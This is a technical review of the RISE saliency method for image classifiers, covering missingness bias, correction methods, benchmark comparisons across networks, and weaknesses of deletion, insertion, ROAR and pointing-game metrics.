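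Deletion+ favours RISE+ because both use the same inlier score. RISE+ gives high values to pixels that keep the inlier score up, so deleting those pixels first tends to lower it early. Suppose that after some deletions one map leaves a probability of 0.3 and an inlier score of 0.5, while another leaves a probability of 0.5 and an inlier score of 0.2. The first map has lowered the classifier's probability more, but the second scores better on Deletion+, with a product of 0.10 against 0.15. The VOC results therefore make the improvement on Deletion+ weak evidence that RISE+ maps are better. They don't prove that the maps are worse, because plain deletion also has problems with strange images.

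In the pointing game, RISE+ gained 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points in three of the four combinations and lost 1.3 points on VOC with VGG16.

Qiu and colleagues also asked 39 adults to compare RISE and RISE+ maps side by side for 10 photographs. For each photograph, they answered 10 questions, such as which map highlighted fewer irrelevant details and which they could rely on more. The questions covered goodness, satisfaction, curiosity, trust and understanding, and the participants preferred RISE+ by a wide margin on all five.

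The researchers drew the 10 photographs at random, but only from those where the two maps looked different, so the study can't show how often RISE+ gives a better-looking map. Participants also couldn't know which details were relevant to the model. They could judge whether a map covered the object neatly, but such a map may still be wrong if the classifier relies on the background.

### Does the strangeness cancel out?

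One reply to this objection is that the model did give those probabilities to those masked images, and RISE estimates their average correctly. If a camera often sees objects partly hidden behind posts or other cars, the user may want to know exactly how the model behaves on such objects. But most users want to know why the model classified the original photograph as it did, and the scores can explain that only if masking simply removes information. A model can also be built to behave differently on masked inputs, as Sridhar and colleagues warn, so its scores on them may not reflect how it treats ordinary photographs.

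Another reply is that averaging over thousands of masks cancels some of the strange effects. To see when this is true, split each score into a part u that reflects the visible information and a part r that is the model's reaction to the masking. The map is then

S(λ) = E[f] + Cov(u, M(λ))/p + Cov(r, M(λ))/p

and only the last term can give a pixel undeserved importance relative to the others.

If every mask lowers the score by the same amount, the last term is zero and the map only shifts. If the model's reaction depends only on how many cells are hidden, the last term is the same for every cell, so their ranking doesn't change. For example, if each hidden cell lowers the score by 0.01 wherever it is, debiased RISE adds 0.01 to every cell's value, which makes irrelevant cells look slightly helpful.

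The error remains if the reaction depends on which part of the picture is hidden. In the example at the start of this section, the score falls only when black surrounds the object, and the background keeps its false 0.3 however many masks the program uses. Real reactions may also multiply the other effects instead of adding to them, so if masking makes a model unsure about everything, the whole map loses contrast.

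### Training the model on masked images

The most direct remedy is to train the model on masked images. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* retrained its networks with half of the patches removed at random. ResNet50 then kept its original predictions much longer as patches were removed. LIME's explanations also improved on a test that removes the patches an explanation ranks highest and counts how many predictions change. LIME's patches did no better than random ones before retraining, but clearly better afterwards. Retraining made little difference to the transformer, which already dropped the tokens for removed patches.

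The drawback of retraining is that it produces a different network, and an explanation of that network may not apply to the one already in use. This matters less if the developers train with masks from the start and deploy that model. The training masks should also resemble the ones used for the explanation, and RISE's large, soft cells are quite unlike small black squares.

Someone who can't retrain the model can train a second one, which Covert and colleagues call a surrogate model, to predict the original model's output on the full image from a masked version. If the surrogate learns this well, it approximates the ideal average over completions without generating any images, and it needs nothing from the original model except its outputs. RISE would then explain the surrogate, so any mistakes the surrogate makes would end up in the map.

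Sridhar and colleagues propose a much lighter correction called MCal. It leaves the model alone and adjusts its raw scores z:

R(z) = Wz + b

W is a table of numbers with a row and a column for each class, and b is a list with one number per class. Training adjusts W and b on pairs of masked and unmasked images until the corrected scores for the masked image predict the model's answer for the unmasked one. Because the bias grows as more of the image is hidden, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level of masking. Most RISE masks hide close to half of the image, so a few corrections might be enough.

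MCal reduced missingness bias about as well as retraining or changing the architecture, and often better. On the brain scans it also improved the explanations from LIME and from SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. Sridhar and colleagues did not test it with RISE. For two classes the correction has 6 numbers to learn, but for ImageNet's 1,000 classes it has about a million, so it would need a simpler W or a great deal of data. MCal also requires the model's raw scores, which commercial products may not provide. Because it only adjusts those scores, it cannot recover the difference if black patches lead the model to the same scores whether or not the tumour is visible.

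## How well does RISE score against other methods, and can the scores be trusted?

RISE came first in most of the comparisons in its original paper. Later studies place it anywhere from first to last, depending on the network, the pictures and the metric.

### The 2018 scores and a rerun

Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet's validation photographs. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion:

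| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE scored best in every column, ahead of even the white-box Grad-CAM. But on ResNet50 it ran the network 8,000 times per photograph, compared with 1,000 times for LIME and 441 for the sliding window. RISE's narrowest lead, over LIME on VGG16 deletion, was 0.003, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.0025 between RISE's own runs.

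The pointing game gave a more mixed result. RISE's strongest rivals were CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that works only on certain architectures, and the contrastive version of excitation backprop, another white-box method. The accuracies on two photograph collections, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, were:

| Method | VGG16, VOC | VGG16, COCO | ResNet50, VOC | ResNet50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | – | – | 90.6% | 58.4% |
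| Contrastive excitation backprop | 80.0% | 49.6% | 89.2% | 57.4% |
| RISE | 87.3% | 50.7% | 88.9% | 55.6% |

RISE ranked first on VGG16 and third on ResNet50. It was the only black-box method in this comparison, so the results don't show how LIME or the sliding window would have ranked.

When Sakowicz reran RISE on all 50,000 validation photographs with the original settings for ResNet50, it scored 0.099 on deletion and 0.658 on insertion. The deletion score is better than the one from 2018, but the insertion score is much worse. Nobody seems to have explained the discrepancy. Sakowicz's lower numerical precision had too small an average effect to account for it.

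Both scores are 8% to 9% below the 2018 values, as we would expect if the probabilities were lower throughout. One possible cause is the choice of class. Petsiuk and colleagues explained the network's top prediction for each photograph. Sakowicz also ran the pointing game, which needs bounding boxes for the class being explained, and ImageNet has them only for the labelled class. If he explained the labelled class throughout, every misclassified photograph would have pulled both scores down. This explanation is a guess. The rerun also didn't include Grad-CAM or LIME, so it can't show whether RISE would still outscore them.

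Qiu and colleagues also reported a deletion score for RISE on ResNet50 and ImageNet, 0.116, and Fel and colleagues reported 0.127. The four published scores differ by up to 0.028, nearly twice RISE's 2018 lead over Grad-CAM, so scores from different papers are not comparable, even for the same method and network. Comparisons within one study are safer. Fel and colleagues found RISE ahead of Grad-CAM by 0.014, about the same lead as in 2018.

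### Transformers and convolutional networks in 2026

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact outlines of the objects. ResNet50 was the only purely convolutional network. The other seven were vision transformers of various designs, some of which included convolutions.

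The table shows pointing game accuracy for four of the methods. The last two columns show sensitivity, which is the largest relative change in the map when the photograph changes very slightly, so a lower value means a more stable map.

| Network | RISE | Sliding window | LIME | Grad-CAM | Sensitivity, RISE | Sensitivity, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 82% | 95% | 94% | 98% | 0.33 | 0.27 |
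| ViT-B/16 | 73% | 76% | 87% | 93% | 0.19 | 1.94 |
| Swin-B | 68% | 78% | 86% | 100% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| PVT-v2 | 68% | 78% | 86% | 84% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| MaxViT-S | 70% | 66% | 80% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 90% | 92% | 90% | 100% | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 92% | 96% | 80% | 70% | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 78% | 88% | 90% | 55% | 0.22 | 1.70 |

On ResNet50, RISE tied for last among the 11 methods that work on that network. It did best on EfficientViT-B1, where it tied for second. RISE, LIME and the sliding window all beat the 61% hit rate of a randomly chosen point on every network. Grad-CAM was usually far ahead but fell below chance on EfficientViT-B2.

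The ranking of the methods changed a lot from one network to another. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 means the same ranking on every network and 0 means no relationship. RISE's 2018 results on ResNet50 and VGG16 therefore don't reliably predict how well it will do on a transformer.

RISE had the best average rank for stability. However, its maps were extremely flat, with concentration scores between 0.02 and 0.04, while LIME scored 0.76 to 0.90. The constant that RISE adds to every pixel would make maps this flat. But Nishankar and colleagues say they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which should have removed most of this effect, so the low scores are puzzling.

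The study also doesn't give the number of masks. A RISE map took 0.67 seconds on average, less than half as long as LIME. At the speed Fel and colleagues measured for ResNet50, RISE could process about 400 masks in that time. Newer hardware may have allowed more, but if the study used far fewer than 8,000, noise would explain some of RISE's weak results in the pointing game.

Nishankar and colleagues used two metrics other than deletion and insertion. Both change parts of the image and check whether the network's score responds as the map predicts. On one of them, the faithfulness estimate, RISE scored highest for three of the eight networks, but the differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

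The methods did not differ significantly on the other metric, faithfulness correlation (p = 0.57). Every method's average was between −0.07 and 0.09, while scores for individual photographs had a standard deviation of about 0.23. This version of the metric changed only 224 input values at a time, less than half a percent of the picture, so the model's score probably changed little.

### Silicon wafers and manufactured goods

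RISE's best and worst recent results come from the same study, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. The study compared RISE with the usual white-box method for each of four networks, which was Grad-CAM for three of them and attention rollout for ViT-Tiny. Attention rollout combines attention weights from all layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final decision. RISE used 4,000 masks and an 8 by 8 grid.

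The first test used 198 maps of silicon wafers, which the networks sorted into nine classes according to the pattern of faulty chips:

| Network | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, usual method | Insertion, RISE | Insertion, usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.093 | 0.221 | 0.818 | 0.689 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.096 | 0.432 | 0.823 | 0.480 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.091 | 0.486 | 0.858 | 0.531 |
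| DenseNet121 | 0.130 | 0.544 | 0.823 | 0.501 |

RISE scored better than the other methods in every test, by a wide margin. Grad-CAM was a weak baseline on ResNet18 and DenseNet121, where it did no better than removing pixels in random order (0.498 and 0.508). But RISE also beat attention rollout, which did much better than random.

The second test used 200 photographs of defective products from MVTec AD. People had outlined the defects, so the study could also measure how well the top half of each map overlapped with them (higher is better). Each cell gives the usual method first and RISE second:

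| Network | Deletion | Insertion | Overlap with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.413 / 0.886 | 0.846 / 0.905 | 0.133 / 0.165 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 / 0.938 | 0.944 / 0.937 | 0.141 / 0.206 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 / 0.709 | 0.909 / 0.927 | 0.102 / 0.162 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 / 0.656 | 0.855 / 0.792 | 0.244 / 0.116 |

Here RISE lost on deletion for three of the four networks. The winner also depended on the metric, so anyone who used only one could have reported a clear winner. For ResNet18 and Swin-Tiny, RISE lost on deletion but won on insertion, and for ViT-Tiny the reverse was true. Deletion and overlap gave opposite rankings on all four networks.

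The study trained each network only once on these photographs, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. It suggests that networks pretrained on ImageNet may respond to masking in more varied ways than the wafer networks, which were trained only on wafers.

### A test that resembles the method

The deletion metric replaces pixels with a constant colour and records the network's score, much as RISE does to make its map. If the network reacts to the colour itself, RISE attributes the reaction to the hidden pixels, and this improves its result on the deletion metric.

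Suppose an image has two regions, A and B, and the network gives the full image 0.9. Hiding A lowers the score by 0.3 with any fill. The content of B doesn't matter, and a natural-looking fill there changes nothing, but a grey patch in B confuses the network and lowers the score by 0.4. RISE with a grey fill ranks B above A. A method that used the natural fill would rank A above B. The deletion scores, with one region removed at each step, are:

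| Order of removal | Deletion with grey | Deletion with the natural fill |
|---|---|---|
| B first, as RISE with grey suggests | 0.525 | 0.825 |
| A first | 0.575 | 0.675 |

The grey test prefers the map that puts the irrelevant region first, and the natural test prefers the other one.

It is hard to say how much this has helped RISE, but sharing a fill value with the metric doesn't guarantee a win. The sliding window also hides pixels behind a constant colour, yet it had the worst scores in 2018. On MVTec AD, both RISE and the deletion test used zeros, and RISE still lost on three networks. RISE's lead on insertion in 2018 is also harder to dismiss, because that test started from a blurred photograph, while RISE's masks faded towards a constant.

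The wafer results are the most open to this objection. The masks, the deletion test and the insertion test all used zero as the fill, the same value that stands for the empty area around the wafer. The study repeated its deletion test with a blur as the fill, but only for the white-box methods. Including RISE would have shown how much of its lead depended on the shared fill.

### Fill values and step sizes

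Petsiuk and colleagues chose different fills for their two metrics. For insertion, they started from a blurred image so that restored pixels wouldn't create sharp-edged shapes that the network could mistake for an object. They report that this raised the scores of all methods. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value because a good classifier can often still recognize what is in small blurred patches, and they wanted to fool it as quickly as possible.

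That aim can fail because a pattern of holes can make a classifier err without removing what it relied on. A map with many scattered high points may score well on deletion simply because removing those pixels covers the picture in specks.

Sakowicz points out that the two fills and two directions make four tests: setting pixels to zero, restoring them from zero, blurring them, and restoring them from a blur. The original metrics are the first and last, which differ in both fill and direction, so if a method wins on one and loses on the other, either difference could be the cause.

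Changing the fill can reverse a ranking. On the wafer maps, ViT-Tiny with attention rollout had the best deletion score among the white-box pairs when the fill was zero (0.221) and nearly the worst when it was a blur (0.693). ResNet18 with Grad-CAM moved from third to first, even though its score worsened from 0.486 to 0.559. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* suggests that blurring a small cluster of faulty chips leaves enough of it visible for the network to recognise, so a map that located the cluster precisely gets a worse score.

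The size of the steps matters too. Sakowicz removed 224 pixels at a time, which takes 224 steps, while the industrial study used 20 steps. Suppose removing pixels in the order of one map lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 after 1% of the pixels and to 0.1 after 6%. With another map, the score stays at 0.9 until 4% and then drops to 0.1. The areas under the first tenth of the curves are:

| Map | Very fine steps | Steps of 5% |
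|---|---|---|
| Early partial drop | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| Later full drop | 0.042 | 0.030 |

Coarse steps reverse the order because they miss what happens between 0% and 5%. The difference is largest for small objects, whose important pixels may all disappear in the first step.

Deletion scores also depend on how many objects are in the picture. In Sakowicz's rerun, RISE averaged 0.096 for photographs with one object and 0.132 for those with five or more. He attributes this to redundancy, because the network can still recognise the class after one of the objects is gone. Even a perfect map would score higher on such a photograph, so a higher deletion score there doesn't necessarily mean a worse map.

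### Retraining after removal

A network that has never seen half-erased pictures may fail on them whichever pixels are missing. ROAR (Remove and Retrain), a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, deals with this by training a new network on the erased pictures:

1. Make a saliency map for every image in the dataset.
2. Erase a fixed share of the most salient pixels in each image.
3. Train the classifier again on the erased images and measure its accuracy.
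4. Repeat with larger shares.

If accuracy falls quickly, the pixels marked as important in the maps carried information about the class. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) report in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking on this test.

However, Sakowicz points out that ROAR measures how much information remains for a new network to learn from, not what the original network used. If a network recognises wolves by the snow around them, a faithful map highlights the snow. With the snow erased, a new network can learn to recognise wolves by their faces and do just as well, so the faithful map gets a bad result.

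ROAR can't grade an individual map, and Sakowicz rejected it because repeated retraining takes too much computation. With RISE, which takes 13.2 seconds per map, one graphics processor would also need about 150 days to produce maps for a million training images before any retraining began.

A later test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), addresses another flaw, which is that the shape of the erased area can reveal the class. If a map traces a bird closely, erasing the salient pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. A retrained network can learn to recognise the hole, so the network's accuracy stays high and the map scores badly because it traced the bird so closely. RISE's rounded, blurry maps probably leave holes that reveal less about the class than those left by maps that follow outlines, which would give RISE an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. ROAD fills each missing pixel with a slightly noisy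 average of its neighbours, which makes the hole harder to see, and it doesn't retrain the network.

### Can the metrics recognise a random map?

A useful metric should at least give real saliency maps better scores than random ones. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that common versions of the deletion test often struggle to do this, and proposed a replacement based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. It works as follows:

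1. Find the classifier's second choice for the photograph. Skip the photograph if Stable Diffusion can't draw that class recognisably.
2. Divide the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and select the most salient 10%.
3. Ask Stable Diffusion to repaint those patches as the second-choice class.
4. If the classifier's answer changes to that class, give the map a score between 0 and 1. Otherwise, give it zero.
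5. Repeat with larger shares, up to 50%.

The score in step 4 depends on a second map, which the same method makes for the new class in the repainted picture. For example, if 30 of that map's top 40 patches lie in the repainted area or were important for the new class before the repainting, the score is 30/40, or 0.75.

The researchers graded several attribution methods, along with random pixel rankings, under each kind of perturbation. They rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the average real method and the random one. A larger distance means a clearer separation:

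| Removed pixels become | ResNet50 | VGG | AlexNet (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blurred | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Repainted | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On a vision transformer, repainting scored only slightly higher than using the average colour (0.57 and 0.54), while deletion scored only 0.19. The older metrics also ranked SmoothGrad, a gradient method, first on all the convolutional networks, but with repainting, Grad-CAM or FullGrad came first. SmoothGrad's maps are scattered across the picture, and the researchers suspect that removing scattered pixels confuses the network regardless of what those pixels show.

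One weakness of the new metric is that it partly checks a method's map against a second map from the same method. A method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would produce two identical maps, and it would get the top score whenever repainting the centre changed the model's answer. Another weakness is that the random baseline consists of scattered pixels, so real maps may be separated from it partly because they are smooth, and random blobs would be a harder test.

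When the new metric and an older one disagreed, people in a survey with 22 participants and 656 responses strongly preferred the maps that the new metric ranked first. This shows that the maps looked convincing but doesn't establish whether they were faithful. The study didn't include RISE.

### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues used breast scans to test the effect of the fill. Their dataset had 1,022 scans, each of one breast, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They trained a vision transformer on 792 of the scans and tested explanations on 116. The network was right 57% of the time. This low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, because a map can be faithful to a poor model.

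They removed patches in steps of 5%, in four ways. "Black" and "white" were values ten standard deviations below and above average, beyond anything in the test scans. "Minimum" was the darkest value in each scan. Attention masking prevented the transformer from using the patch at all. The deletion scores for a random ranking and three of the methods were:

| Ranking | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
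|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

When masked regions were filled with extreme black, Grad-CAM beat the random ranking by only 0.008, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat random by 0.176. Filling with the darkest value in the scan also separated Grad-CAM from random far better than extreme black did.

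Poolpol and colleagues' results show that an extreme fill hides the difference between good maps and random ones. The evidence is less clear for their conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. The top two methods changed places, but their confidence intervals overlap under every fill.

They also warn against comparing class-specific maps with attention maps that are the same for every class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. RISE wasn't in the study, but its maps are class-specific, so it would have the same advantage over attention rollout. That may explain part of its lead on the wafer maps with ViT-Tiny.

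### Agreement with people

The pointing game avoids masking, but it tests whether the map matches a person's judgement of where the object is. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises the car partly by the road, a map that highlights the road correctly reflects what the network used but counts as a miss. The game also counts a map as a hit if it highlights the car, even when the network ignored the car.

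A high accuracy may also mean very little, because in the photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used, the boxes covered 59% of the picture on average and most objects were near the centre. Any map with a single peak in the middle would do well, even one made without using the network. On ResNet50, eight of the 11 methods scored at least 92%.

They therefore added a stricter version, which measures the share of a map's total value inside the object's exact outline. A flat map would score 0.18. Grad-CAM, which had perfect scores in the ordinary pointing game, scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on the stricter version, and no method scored above 0.60 on any network.

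Nishankar and colleagues didn't compute the share of a map's total that lies on the object for RISE, and the constant RISE adds to every pixel would distort that score. If an object covers 18% of the picture and the map has a value of 0.9 there and 0.7 everywhere else, only 22% of the total lies on the object. Subtracting 0.7 from every pixel raises that to 100% without changing which pixels rank highest. A fair comparison would have to remove the constant first.

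Even exact outlines show only where the object is, not what the network used. In the breast MRI study, most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their deletion scores differed widely.

### Planting the evidence

Researchers can get around this by deciding in advance what the network will rely on. They add a marker to the training pictures of one class, train the network, and check that its answers follow the marker when they move it to other pictures. A faithful map should then highlight the marker. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues used synthetic markers this way to test D-RISE, the version of RISE for object detectors. Real classifiers can rely on markers too. Sakowicz mentions one that had learned to recognise horses by a watermark.

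If the network clearly depends on the marker and the map misses it, the map is wrong, and we can judge this without relying on human opinion or a fill value. Success is harder to interpret because a marker is usually small, distinct and sufficient by itself, which makes it an easy target for RISE. Finding it doesn't show that RISE would also find evidence that is spread over the whole picture or that needs several parts to be visible together.

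The marker's position also matters because RISE's maps are blurry. A marker in an empty corner is easy to identify, but one 20 pixels from a horse's head would merge with it on the map. The network may also have learned to use both the marker and the horse, in which case a map that highlights both is correct. Researchers therefore need to test the network with each one removed before they can grade the map.
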